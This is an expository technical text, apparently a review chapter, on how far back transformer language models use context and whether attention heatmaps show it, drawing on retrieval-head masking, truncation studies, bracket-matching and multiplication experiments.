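In the recall test, each text contained four facts with the same sentence structure and different made-up names. Two distractors came first, then the target fact, then filler, then a third distractor and the cue. A trial counted as a success if the model ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen 25 percent of the time by chance. Each distance had 200 trials.

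| Tokens back | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14.5% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| 30 | 14.5% | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| 50 | 15.5% | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| 80 | 10.0% | 58.5% | 84.0% |

Dangal and Shakya argue that attention decay does not predict recall. Their main evidence is that OPT recalls far more than LLaMA-1B at 80 tokens, and LLaMA's attention decays faster. They say this is the opposite of what decay would predict.

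If fading attention caused forgetting, models whose attention fades faster should recall less. LLaMA-1B recalls less than OPT, and at 80 tokens it gives the average token about half as much attention. GPT-2 also fits, with the steepest decay and the worst recall. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, and GPT-2 is about a tenth of the size of the other two, which could explain its poor recall. Still, this limited comparison supports the view that the paper rejects.

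The changes within each model are better evidence for the paper's conclusion. Between 10 and 80 tokens, mean attention in LLaMA-1B falls by 81 percent while recall rises from 35.5 to 58.5 percent. In OPT, mean attention falls by 70 percent while recall rises from 36 to 84 percent. If mean attention limited recall, recall should fall too.

The distance to the target fact also sets the spacing between the facts. At 10 tokens the target is right next to the last distractor, and at 80 there is a long gap between them, so the right name may be easier to tell apart at the longer distance. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge this confound and therefore rely on comparisons between models at the same distance, which give the opposite result.

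The attention curve also comes from Wikipedia text, not from the recall prompts. A model could give little attention on average to tokens 80 places back but a lot to one name there. To settle the question, you would have to keep the facts equally spaced, put filler between the last fact and the cue, and measure the attention that specific heads give to the target name.

### Is attention an explanation?

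Dangal and Shakya present their result as part of a debate that started in 2019 with much simpler models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied classifiers in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and a single attention layer then weights the words. One of these classifiers judged a movie review negative while attending mostly to the word "waste". With the rest of the model fixed, Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same prediction. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible, so highlighting either one is misleading.

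They found that, across their datasets, very different weights usually gave nearly the same output, and shuffling the weights often changed little. Attention also agreed only modestly with other measures of which words matter. For movie reviews, the rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of deleting words one at a time.

The correlation between attention and gradients rose to 0.65 when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately. They think the recurrent network lowered the correlation because it mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector before attention is applied. This is an argument for LongAttn's first-layer maps, whose cells do link the words printed on the axes. But the first layer also lacks the context needed to identify which distant words matter.

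Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that training shapes a model's attention weights together with the rest of the network, so the weights can't vary independently. Jain and Wallace had changed them by hand, one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

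Their simplest test replaced the attention weights with uniform ones and retrained the model. On two news datasets this lowered F1, a measure of accuracy, by less than one point, so the learned weights contributed little there. On the task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes that averaged 1,858 tokens, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Jain and Wallace had also found it hard to change the weights on positive cases in this dataset without changing the prediction, probably because a few words decide the answer. Both results suggest that attention is most informative when a long text contains a few decisive words. The comparison with uniform weights is also useful for LongAttn, because its average score is so close to the score that uniform weights would give.

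Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, although the resulting attention was less extreme than Jain and Wallace's alternatives. To test whether the alternative weights were as good as the originals, they used each set as fixed weights in a small network that processes each word in isolation. On movie reviews, that network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform ones and 0.700 with the alternatives. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter that the alternatives mostly lack, although the alternatives did equally well on one of the four datasets.

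The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights exist, and that researchers should therefore be cautious about treating a heatmap as the one faithful account of a prediction. They argue that attention can still give a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a reader but doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. Faithful explanations matter for long-range dependencies because the aim is to find out whether the model used the distant token.

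Neither study used transformers, and evidence from language models is mixed. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) tested ten models with questions about what a user believes when the belief is false. In all ten, the last token of the prompt attended more to the false claim when the model answered wrongly. The difference was significant in nine models, and it persisted after adjusting for claim length. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), models had to avoid a particular word. Where most of the failures occurred, attention to that word in the instruction was almost the same when the models failed (0.011) as when they succeeded (0.012).

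## Shortened contexts and planted facts: what models read from far back

You can test whether a model uses distant text without looking at its attention. If you remove or scramble the text and the predictions get worse, the model was using it. You can also plant a fact far back and ask for it, as Dangal and Shakya did at up to 80 tokens. Both tests also work at 100,000 tokens, and you can compare the results with the attention maps.

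### Removing the distant text

In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested the Routing Transformer, a 490-million-parameter model that could read 8,192 tokens at once. They gave it passages of different lengths from old books and measured how well it predicted ten tokens near the end. Perplexity fell as the passages grew to about 2,000 tokens and then stayed flat.

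The average hid some exceptions. About a tenth of the tokens had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and the model kept getting better at predicting these as the context grew to the full 8,000 tokens. Distant text helped more with fiction than with non-fiction. In one novel, the model had learned to count chapters. When the researchers changed the heading "Chapter IV", 2,300 tokens back, to "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" in the next heading rose by more than 10, so its probability fell by a factor of thousands.

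Sun and colleagues then shuffled all the words more than 2,000 tokens back, or replaced them with text from another book. Neither change hurt the model's predictions much overall. They also pasted an exact copy of the passage to be predicted into the earlier text. The copy helped a lot within 512 tokens but not at all beyond 2,000. The model seemed to keep track of which words had occurred far back but not their order. These results may reflect the model's design as much as transformers in general, because only the top two of its 22 layers could pick out distant tokens by content, while the other 20 attended locally.

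Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, made the test much finer. They ran GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with every context length from 1 to 1,023 tokens. Let $D(c)$ be the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the prediction from the full context and the prediction from the last $c$ tokens. The score of the token $c$ places back is the drop in divergence when the context grows to include it:

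$$\Delta(c) = D(c-1) - D(c)$$

One of their examples is a *Harry Potter* passage in which an owl swoops through a dining room and a guest turns out to be "mortally afraid of birds". Suppose that the divergence is 1.9 when the context starts just after "owl" and 0.7 when it includes "owl". The score of "owl" for predicting "birds" is then 1.2. (These numbers are invented, but "owl" did cause one of the large drops.)

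Most of the improvement came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. The exception was proper nouns, which were the hardest words to predict from short contexts but became easier to predict than ordinary nouns at 162 tokens and kept improving.

Unlike attention weights, these scores can be negative and needn't sum to 1. A token's score also reflects only information that the later text doesn't already supply. If a name occurs 30 and 600 tokens back, the far mention may score close to zero even if a head attends strongly to both. So a token can have a dark cell in the attention map and a low score without either method being wrong.

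Truncation also shows roughly which layers bring in distant text. If you cut a text to its last five tokens, the residual stream at the final token is most similar to the full-text version in the early layers, and the two diverge gradually over about the first ten layers. This fits Vig and Belinkov's finding that attention distance in GPT-2 is greatest in the deepest layers. But with a ten-token context, the residual stream diverges from the full-text version in the same layers. Ten tokens back is usually still in the same sentence, so this test doesn't separate links within a sentence from links across a chapter.

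### What newer models do on the same tests

Newer measurements no longer show the plateau at 2,000 tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that perplexity in three long-context models fell steadily as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. Lufkin and colleagues found no plateau in even longer texts. Training may explain part of the change. Scheibner and colleagues tracked a model with 1.7 billion parameters as it learned and found that its predictions from short contexts quickly neared their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly.

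Most tokens may not need distant text, even when average prediction error keeps falling as the context grows. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took tokens that Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B predicted correctly and confidently from up to 7,000 tokens of text, and looked for the shortest context that gave the same result. For 75 to 80 percent of these tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. This probably understates the role of distant text, because it counts only the top prediction. When they compared the whole probability distribution instead, more tokens needed long contexts.

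*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) gives a more precise figure for the share of long-range tokens in government reports of about 32,000 tokens. It counts a token as long-range if a reference model predicts it easily with the full context and its loss rises by more than 2 when the context is cut to the nearest 4,096 tokens. A rise of that size means the token's probability falls by a factor of at least seven. Only 1.42 percent of tokens qualified, or about 466 per document, and the number per document ranged from 6 to 7,127. Another 25 percent were easy to predict with the full context but slightly easier with the local context alone.

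These results are compatible because most tokens need only the nearby text, a small minority depend heavily on something thousands of tokens back, and many others are predicted slightly better or worse with more context. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* found that at almost every doubling of the context, predictions improved for more than 40 percent of tokens, but this counts any improvement, however tiny.

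Newer models also respond to the order of distant text. Lufkin and colleagues cut the earlier text into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffled them, leaving the chunk next to the predicted text in place. Shuffling made the earlier text less helpful, and the effect was larger with smaller chunks. Shuffling had made almost no difference for the Routing Transformer.

Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured how the value of word order changes with distance. He gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B text from ten collections in six language families, once intact and once with the words scrambled, and extended the context step by step. The extra benefit of intact text fell roughly as 1 divided by the distance and was still positive at nearly 1,000 tokens. At this rate, a token 500 places back contributes a tenth as much as one 50 places back.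 But the stretch from 100 to 1,000 places back contains ten times as many tokens as the stretch from 10 to 100, so the two contribute about equally.

Dangal and Shakya found that average attention also roughly halved with each doubling of distance. The maps and the predictions therefore have similar average profiles, although Dangal and Shakya measured attention only up to 95 tokens.

In Barenholtz's controls, perplexity fell with longer contexts even on sequences of random tokens, which contain no long-range dependencies, and it fell at a rate similar to that for real text. The models presumably used the extra tokens to identify the kind of sequence they were reading. A drop in perplexity in the simpler truncation tests is therefore not enough to show that a model uses long-range dependencies. Keeping the tokens in order gave almost no benefit on the random sequences, as expected. However,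 Barenholtz's baseline scrambles nearby words as well as distant ones. A model trained on normal text may handle fully scrambled text badly, which could exaggerate the value of order, so Lufkin and colleagues avoided full scrambling.

On benchmarks, the effect of shortening a context depends on what is cut. *LooGLE v2* (2025) kept the beginning and end of long documents and removed the middle. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 16.0 with 16,000 tokens and 24.2 with 128,000, so it made some use of the middle. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compared cutting the middle with cutting only irrelevant text, in three Claude models and GPT-5.5. On the two tests with the clearest contrast, cutting the middle hurt performance badly because it usually deleted the answer. Cutting only irrelevant text did not hurt performance, and it helped the smaller Claude models on one of these tests.

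### How a retrieval score works

A benchmark score doesn't show which attention heads retrieved the distant text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies them using planted facts, in a test known as needle in a haystack. You insert a sentence into a long, unrelated text saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Then you ask the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco is. The rest of the text doesn't answer the question, so a model that repeats the sentence must have copied it.

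The score for each head comes from its attention map:

1. While the model writes its answer, take the head's row of the map for each new token.
2. Find the token that gets the most attention in that row.
3. Count a copy if that token is inside the planted sentence and is the same as the token the model is writing.
4. Divide the number of planted tokens copied by the number of tokens in the planted sentence.

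Here is an invented example for one head. It treats each word as one token and the planted text as six words long.

| Model writes | Token with the most attention | Copy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eat | "eat" in the planted text | yes |
| a | first token of the input | no |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the planted text | yes |
| in | "sandwich" in the planted text | no |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the planted text | yes |
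| Park | "Park" in the planted text | yes |

The head copied four of the six tokens, so its score is 0.67. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the sentence planted at ten different depths. They called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head.

The score depends only on which token gets the largest weight in each row of the attention map. A weight of 0.05 on the right word counts if every other weight is smaller, but a weight of 0.4 doesn't if the first token gets 0.5. Since sinks take a large share of attention in most heads, the score can miss a head that reads the planted text but gives a sink more weight.

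In models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, 3 to 6 percent of heads passed the threshold, and between 45 and 73 percent scored zero. A model's retrieval heads stayed largely the same after further training on longer texts or on chat, with a correlation above 0.8 between scores before and after. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained for 80,000-token contexts, 12 heads copied at least part of the planted sentence in every test. Weaker heads did so only for certain words or texts.

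Like the repeated-phrase head in GPT-2, these heads copy from an earlier passage, but they can start from a question that is worded differently.

### Masking the heads

To test whether the output depends on these heads, Wu and colleagues masked them, starting with the highest-scoring. With the top 50 heads (about 5 percent of the total) masked, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking 50 random heads had a much smaller effect.

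With only the strongest retrieval heads masked, a model might remember the sandwich but forget Dolores Park. With more masked, it wrote fluent but invented advice, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. In some failures without masking, when the model made up an answer, the maps showed its retrieval heads attending mostly to the first token, the usual attention sink.

Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the experiment with newer models and a random five-character passphrase. He used a simpler score, which measures how often a head attends most strongly to the planted sentence at the position where the answer begins. In four models, between 4.1 and 8.5 percent of heads qualified as retrieval heads. Zeroing the outputs of 87 of these heads in OLMo-2-7B lowered recall from 100 percent to 0, while zeroing 58 in Qwen2.5-7B lowered it only to 58 percent.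 Zeroing the same number of random heads had no effect in either model.

The partial result for Qwen may mean that the score missed some of the heads that matter. When Bayram used a stricter score closer to the original one, the two methods shared only 22 percent of Qwen's retrieval heads and 47 percent of OLMo's. The count also changes with the length of the test texts. So a count such as 58 retrieval heads depends on how the maps are read, but the drop in recall is direct evidence that some of those heads matter.

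Attention heads found at one input length also affect retrieval at others. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) found that the heads identified in 8,000-token and 128,000-token inputs to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B only partly overlapped. But masking the heads found at 8,000 tokens cut text retrieval at 100,000 to 131,000 tokens to 9.1 percent, and image retrieval to zero. Masking the heads found at 128,000 tokens eliminated retrieval in the shorter inputs.

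Bayram also tested which parts of a retrieval head do the matching. In the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2, he zeroed the 32 entries (of 128) that rotary position embedding rotates most slowly, which cut recall to 18 percent. Zeroing 32 random entries left recall at 98 percent. This fits Urrutia and colleagues' finding that symbolic heads rely mostly on slow rotations.

### When the answer isn't in the words it attends to

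Wu and colleagues' score requires the attended token and the written token to be identical, but for many questions they differ. Suppose a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who lives in France. A head that attended to "Eiffel Tower" and pushed the model towards writing "Yuki" would score zero.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, scored heads by what they add to the answer:

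$$\phi = \alpha \,(u \cdot o)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight on a token, $o$ is that token's value vector after the head's output matrix, and $u$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of the correct answer. A head's total is the sum of $\phi$ over the planted sentence, minus the average sum over other stretches of text of the same length. Unlike the vector-length weighting used by Kobayashi and colleagues, this method takes direction into account.

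In the paper's illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30, but its output is roughly orthogonal to the answer direction, so $\phi$ is about 0. Another head gives it a weight of only 0.08 but has a $\phi$ of 1.3. A heatmap makes the first head look nearly four times as important, although it contributes almost nothing to the answer.

To compare methods, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 top-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B and asked it 800 questions of this indirect kind about texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The table shows ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

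| How they chose the 50 heads | ROUGE-L afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| No heads removed | 0.401 |
| Copying score, from indirect questions | 0.337 |
| Copying score, from literal questions | 0.292 |
| Attention to the planted sentence, compared with other text | 0.148 |
| Contribution to the answer | 0.000 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Removing heads chosen for pushing towards the answer might hurt performance whether or not they retrieve anything, so Gema and colleagues also removed heads that pushed just as strongly towards the answer but drew on text outside the planted sentence. Performance hardly changed. The top 50 heads also seem specific to retrieval, since the model could still recall facts from training and do simple arithmetic without them.

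The method in the fourth row uses only attention weights and doesn't require the head to copy a word, and it recovers much of the effect. So the copying score does badly on these questions largely because it looks for copying, not only because it relies on attention. Across the six models, the attention-only method was about as good as the contribution score in two, worse in three and better in one. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the top 20 heads picked by the attention-only method left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for those picked by the contribution score.

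The contribution score measures only what a head adds directly to the final prediction, so it can undervalue a head that retrieves the distant fact in an early layer for later layers to use. Gema and colleagues checked this with other methods in three models and still found the important heads mostly in the upper layers.

The method used to switch off a head can also matter. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) points out that interfering with a head's queries changes where it attends, but the head still produces an output. Bayram set heads' outputs to zero, while Gema and colleagues replaced heads' queries with an average query.

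### Asking by name and asking by description

Oskin used planted facts to test how far back a model can look something up, and what the question has to contain. He hid a seven-digit code in a long text, attached to a particular word, along with three other codes in the same format. Some questions used the word itself, and others described the thing without sharing any content word with the passage, for example by asking about a pet when the passage mentioned a cat. The models could attend to the whole text.

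| Question and position of the fact | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Described, 1,000 tokens back | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Described, 5,000 tokens back | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Described, 20,000 tokens back | – | 17% | 75% |
| Described, near the limit | 7–11% | 9–16% | 0% |
| Named, near the limit | 89% | 94% | 94% |

The limit is 32,000 tokens for Mistral and 128,000 for the Llama models. Where the table gives a range, the lower figure is for prompts with a worked example and the higher figure is for prompts without one.

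The larger model handles descriptions much further back, but at 128,000 tokens it failed all 82 times. Picking one of the four codes at random would have been right a quarter of the time, so the models weren't just guessing among them. The filler text also changed between the near and far tests for Llama-3.1-8B, though not for Mistral.

At long range, the models could still read the fact but failed to get from the description to the passage. When Oskin had them first write down the name of the thing described, Mistral went from 9 to 56 correct answers out of 81 and Llama-3.1-8B from 13 to 61. Given the correct name, Llama-3.1-8B read the code in all 59 cases. The indirect questions that Gema and colleagues used sat within 5,000 tokens, where descriptions still often work. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 handle descriptions.

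A passage's position matters much less than the words it contains. Oskin changed the stored position of a planted code in 25 ways, including moving all the distant text to a single position, and Mistral read the code in all 7,500 trials, none of which had competing codes. But moving a code far beyond the positions seen in training caused failures.

When there are competing codes, the point at which the passage becomes visible matters a lot. Oskin hid the passage from every token before a chosen point in the question. Mistral read the code 75 times out of 81 when the passage became visible one token before the name in the question, and never when it became visible one token after. In a smaller test, the passage also had to stay visible while the model wrote the digits. So a lookup by name involves at least two rows of the attention map, the row for the name in the question and the rows for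 the digits of the answer. Plotting only the row for the first digit can miss the step where the model finds the right passage.

### What small weights mean for a heatmap

In 16 tests with a fact planted in a 128,000-token text, an average of 6.7% of attention went to distant tokens when the fact was successfully retrieved. The peak was 23.5%, in layer 15. The average presumably excludes the first token, the attention sink, which usually receives more than 6.7% by itself. Oskin does not break the results down by head.

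These weights would be almost invisible in an ordinary heatmap. If the planted sentence has 20 tokens and receives all of the 0.067, each of its cells averages about 0.003, which is indistinguishable from white on a colour scale from 0 to 1. At the layer 15 peak, the cells would average 0.012, which is also very pale. Even so, 0.003 is about 400 times what each token would get if the model spread its attention evenly over the whole text.

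Averaging over heads makes this worse. In a layer with 32 heads, an average of 0.235 on far tokens could mean that every head gives the distant text about a quarter of its attention, or that seven or eight heads give it nearly all of theirs while the rest give it almost none. The masking experiments make the uneven split more plausible, because fewer than a tenth of heads qualified as retrieval heads and removing them could destroy recall. A map of one retrieval head may therefore show a clear dark patch where the layer average shows almost nothing.

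Absolute attention weight is a poor guide to which cells matter, because a pale cell can matter more than a darker one. It is more useful to compare the same cells between a run where the model reads the fact and one where it doesn't. In Oskin's tests, when the passage became visible only after the model had started answering, it got 5 to 8 percent of the attention it received when it was there from the start, and the model read the code once in 81 attempts. After the model processed the question again with the passage present, it read the code all 81 times.

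## Bracket matching, multiplication and chained look-ups

If you plant a fact in a long text, you know where the answer is. In some artificial tasks, the rules determine every token that the right prediction depends on, so you can check whether a model that answers correctly has the expected attention links. Most inputs in these experiments are only 20 to 100 tokens long, so the experiments test how models connect separated tokens rather than how far back they can reach.

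### Matching brackets

In a Dyck language, every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type, and the pairs nest properly. For example, "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, and a bounded Dyck language sets a maximum depth. The only closing bracket allowed next is the partner of the most recent bracket that is still open. That bracket can be a long way back, as in "([][][])", where the last bracket must match the first.

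A programmer would match brackets with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its closing bracket arrives. The obvious way to do the same with attention is for each token to attend to the bracket at the top of the stack. The heatmap would then have one dark cell per row, which researchers call a stack-like pattern.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a transformer can do without this pattern. They considered two-layer models in which the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. Under some technical conditions, the model can predict optimally on strings of any length if and only if the second layer satisfies a balance condition:

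$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^{T}\, W_K^{T} W_Q\, (e_1 - e_2) = 0$$

Here $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ are the first-layer vectors of a matched pair, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are those of any two closing brackets that might be attending, and $W_K$ and $W_Q$ produce the keys and queries. Under this condition, the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner differ by the same amount whichever closing bracket is attending. The value vectors can then make each matched pair cancel out.

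Cancelling is necessary because inserting more matched pairs into a string doesn't change the right answer. If each pair left a small remainder in the head's output, the remainders would add up and obscure the one bracket that matters.

This condition hardly restricts what the map looks like, and even uniform attention satisfies it. Suppose the prefix is "([][]" with a start token in front, and the last bracket attends to each of the six tokens with weight 1/6. Each opening bracket's value adds 1 to an entry reserved for its type and depth, and its partner's value subtracts 1 from the same entry. The two square pairs cancel, which leaves 1/6 in the entry for a round bracket at depth 1. The feed-forward part can use this entry to determine that the next closing bracket must be round. The cell for "(" is as dark as every other cell in the row, although the answer depends entirely on "(".

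### What trained models do with brackets

We can't tell from a theorem about possible solutions which one training will produce. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy, but most of their attention maps were not stack-like.

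The maps also varied from one training run to the next. The researchers trained 40 models from different random starting weights and compared pairs of them by summing the squared differences between the cells of their maps for one 16-bracket string. The average difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, versus 2.85 for purely random maps. The average fell to 0.24 when they forced the first layer to output only type and depth, so the first layer's freedom in what it outputs probably accounts for much of the variety.

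Models that came closer to the balance condition did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Training the models to ignore extra matched pairs at the start of a string brought them closer to balance and improved their performance on these strings. Balance depends on the values as well as the attention weights, so an attention heatmap alone can't show whether a model meets the condition.

Wen and colleagues also found clear attention patterns that don't explain the model's behavior. They trained a one-layer model to copy a bracket string, and it reached over 90 percent accuracy while seeming to attend only to closing brackets. That pattern can't explain how the model copied the opening brackets. Copying doesn't require attention, because the residual stream already holds each token.

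*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, the 2026 paper that blocked single links between brackets, reports very different results. Its models also had two layers with one head each, but they had 20 to 40 bracket types and depths of 10 to 18. The second layer put 0.98 to 0.997 of its attention weight on the correct opening bracket, a nearly perfect stack-like pattern. For pairs at least 10 places apart, blocking the link to that bracket reduced accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link.

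The number of bracket types may explain part of the disagreement. The cancelling solution in Wen and colleagues' proof uses a separate direction for each combination of type and depth. Their experiments needed 8 directions, which fit into vectors of 50 entries. The models with 20 types and a depth of 10 would need 200 directions, but their vectors had at most 64 entries, so looking up one bracket may have been much easier to learn. The two sets of models also differed in training length and position encoding.

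The same 2026 paper tested a small artificial version of English in which a verb had to agree with its subject across up to three intervening phrases. Blocking the link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs, but not in the fourth, where the model was just as accurate without the block. A missing pattern in the map and a null result from an ablation are therefore equally weak evidence that a dependency is missing.

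### Which digits a product depends on

Multiplication is harder because each digit of the answer needs several distant digits at once. Write both numbers with the units digit first, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units. The digit $c_k$ of the product is then:

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \rfloor$$

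$s_k$ is the sum of the digit products whose positions add up to $k$, $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous digit, and $\hat{c}_k$ is the running total.

In 8331 × 5015, the digit products for the third digit from the right sum to $s_2 = a_0b_2 + a_1b_1 + a_2b_0 = 0 + 3 + 15 = 18$, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the digits of the two factors, counted from the right starting at 0. The previous digit's total was 16, so it carries 1. The total is now 19, and the model should write 9 and carry 1. Because of the carries, this digit depends on six of the sixteen digit products, and the next one depends on ten.

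*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compared two ways of training a two-layer model with four heads per layer on products like this one. With standard training, the model got about 81 percent of the individual digits right, but only about 1 percent of the full answers. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

The second method, which the paper calls implicit chain-of-thought, first trained the model on problems with the intermediate steps written out. It then removed a few tokens of those steps each round until only the question and the answer remained. This model reached 100 percent accuracy.

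### How the successful model stores partial products

The successful model uses its first layer to store digit products in tokens along the way and its second layer to fetch them. At each token after the first few, each first-layer head attends to just two digits, one from each number. Their product can then be recovered from that token's vector. For the third digit of the answer, the storage looks like this, with the values from 8331 × 5015 filled in:

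| Token that stores the products | Digits its heads attend to | Products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $b_0$ | $a_2$ and $b_0$ | 15 |
| $b_2$ | $a_1$ and $b_1$; $a_0$ and $b_2$ | 3 and 0 |
| $c_0$ | $a_1$ and $b_0$; $a_0$ and $b_1$ | 15 and 1 |

The first three products are the ones in $s_2$, and the last two provide the carry. The remaining product, $a_0b_0$, has little influence on this digit, and the paper does not establish how the model gets it.

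When the model is about to write the third digit, two second-layer heads attend to these three tokens and to three others ($b_3$, $c_1$ and a separator). None of the six is a digit of the first number, 8331, although one head may give $a_0$ a small weight. Someone who saw only the second layer's attention map could easily conclude that the answer hardly depends on the first number.

The paper confirmed the dependencies by replacing one digit of the question at a time and measuring how much the score of each answer digit changed, using 1,000 problems for every combination. The successful model responded to the digits that the arithmetic requires. In the model with standard training, the middle digits of the answer did not respond properly to the early digits of the question. This is good evidence about what the output depends on, but the evidence for the storage scheme is weaker because it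 comes mainly from averaged attention maps.

### What the failing model lacks, and a repair

The model with standard training learned the first two digits and the last one almost immediately, then the third, but never learned the four middle digits. Only those four were still producing a training signal, but their loss stayed flat. The paper concludes that the model was stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights improves the predictions.

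To test this, the paper added a second training goal. Two heads in the second layer had to provide the running total $\hat{c}_k$ at each digit, through a simple linear readout:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k}\left(z^h_k - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

Here $z^h_k$ is the value read from head $h$ at digit $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra training objective. In the example, the heads would be trained to give 19 at the third digit. With this addition, the same two-layer model reached 99 percent accuracy without seeing any written-out steps.

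The repair is specific to multiplication, since somebody has to know that the running total is the useful quantity and supply it.

Like the first successful model, the repaired model stores products in intermediate tokens. But one of its second-layer heads attends directly to all the digits that the current answer digit needs, so that head's heatmap shows the true dependencies. Two models of the same size can therefore solve the same problem with the same dependencies, even though only one has an attention map that shows them.

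### Does multiplication have to be long-range?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long distances in multiplication come from writing the numbers in a line. Wei instead lays out two binary numbers on a grid in which cell $(i, j)$ contains $a_i b_j$. A network with 321 parameters repeatedly updates every cell, using only the cells next to it. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it correctly multiplied every tested pair up to 4,096 bits. A transformer learned the single update step perfectly on the same grid, but failed on longer numbers when it had to repeat the step many times.

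This is a good argument that the distance between two tokens depends on how you write the problem down, but I don't think it shows that the dependency is an illusion. The grid already contains every digit product, which the two-layer transformer had to work out through attention. Information also still has to travel from one end of the grid to the other, in about as many steps as the numbers have bits. Wei doesn't count this as long-range dependency because each step is local. But the steps form a relay, and a picture of any single step would show only links between neighbours.

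### A chain of four look-ups

Some questions require a series of look-ups in which each answer tells you what to look up next. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, calls this the retrieval problem and gives an example from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The article says that llamas live in herds and that a cria is a baby llama. To predict the word "herd" in a later sentence about crias, a model has to look up "cria" to find "llama", then look up "llama" to find "herd".

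Muşat proved that a chain of $D$ look-ups needs at least $\log_3(2D)$ layers, assuming that a token can attend only to tokens it already shares some information with. Under this assumption, each layer can at most roughly triple the stretch of the chain that a token has information about. A chain of 4 look-ups therefore needs at least 2 layers, and a chain of 100 needs at least 5.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved an upper bound on the number of layers needed for a similar task. For a chain of $k$ look-ups, $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough, even in a causal model with one head per layer. For example, 4 layers are enough for 4 look-ups, and 8 are enough for 100. This works because all tokens do their look-ups at the same time, and later look-ups can reuse the results.

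For an example with four look-ups, suppose each pair of names is a person followed by their boss, and the text is "Dana Eve, Cal Dana, Bea Cal, Ann Bea, Ann". The model has to go four levels up from the last "Ann", so the right answer is "Eve". Any amount of other text could stand between the pairs.

1. In layer 1, every name attends to the name just before it. Each boss now also carries the name of the person who reports to them.
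2. In layer 2, every name finds the pair in which it comes first and attends to the boss in that pair. The last "Ann" gets "Bea". At the same time, the "Bea" in "Ann Bea" gets "Cal", the "Cal" in "Bea Cal" gets "Dana", and the "Dana" in "Cal Dana" gets "Eve".
3. In layer 3, every name attends to the same place again and picks up what that token has just fetched. The last "Ann" gets "Cal", along with its position. The "Cal" in "Bea Cal" gets "Eve".
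4. In layer 4, the last "Ann" attends to the "Cal" in "Bea Cal" and gets "Eve".

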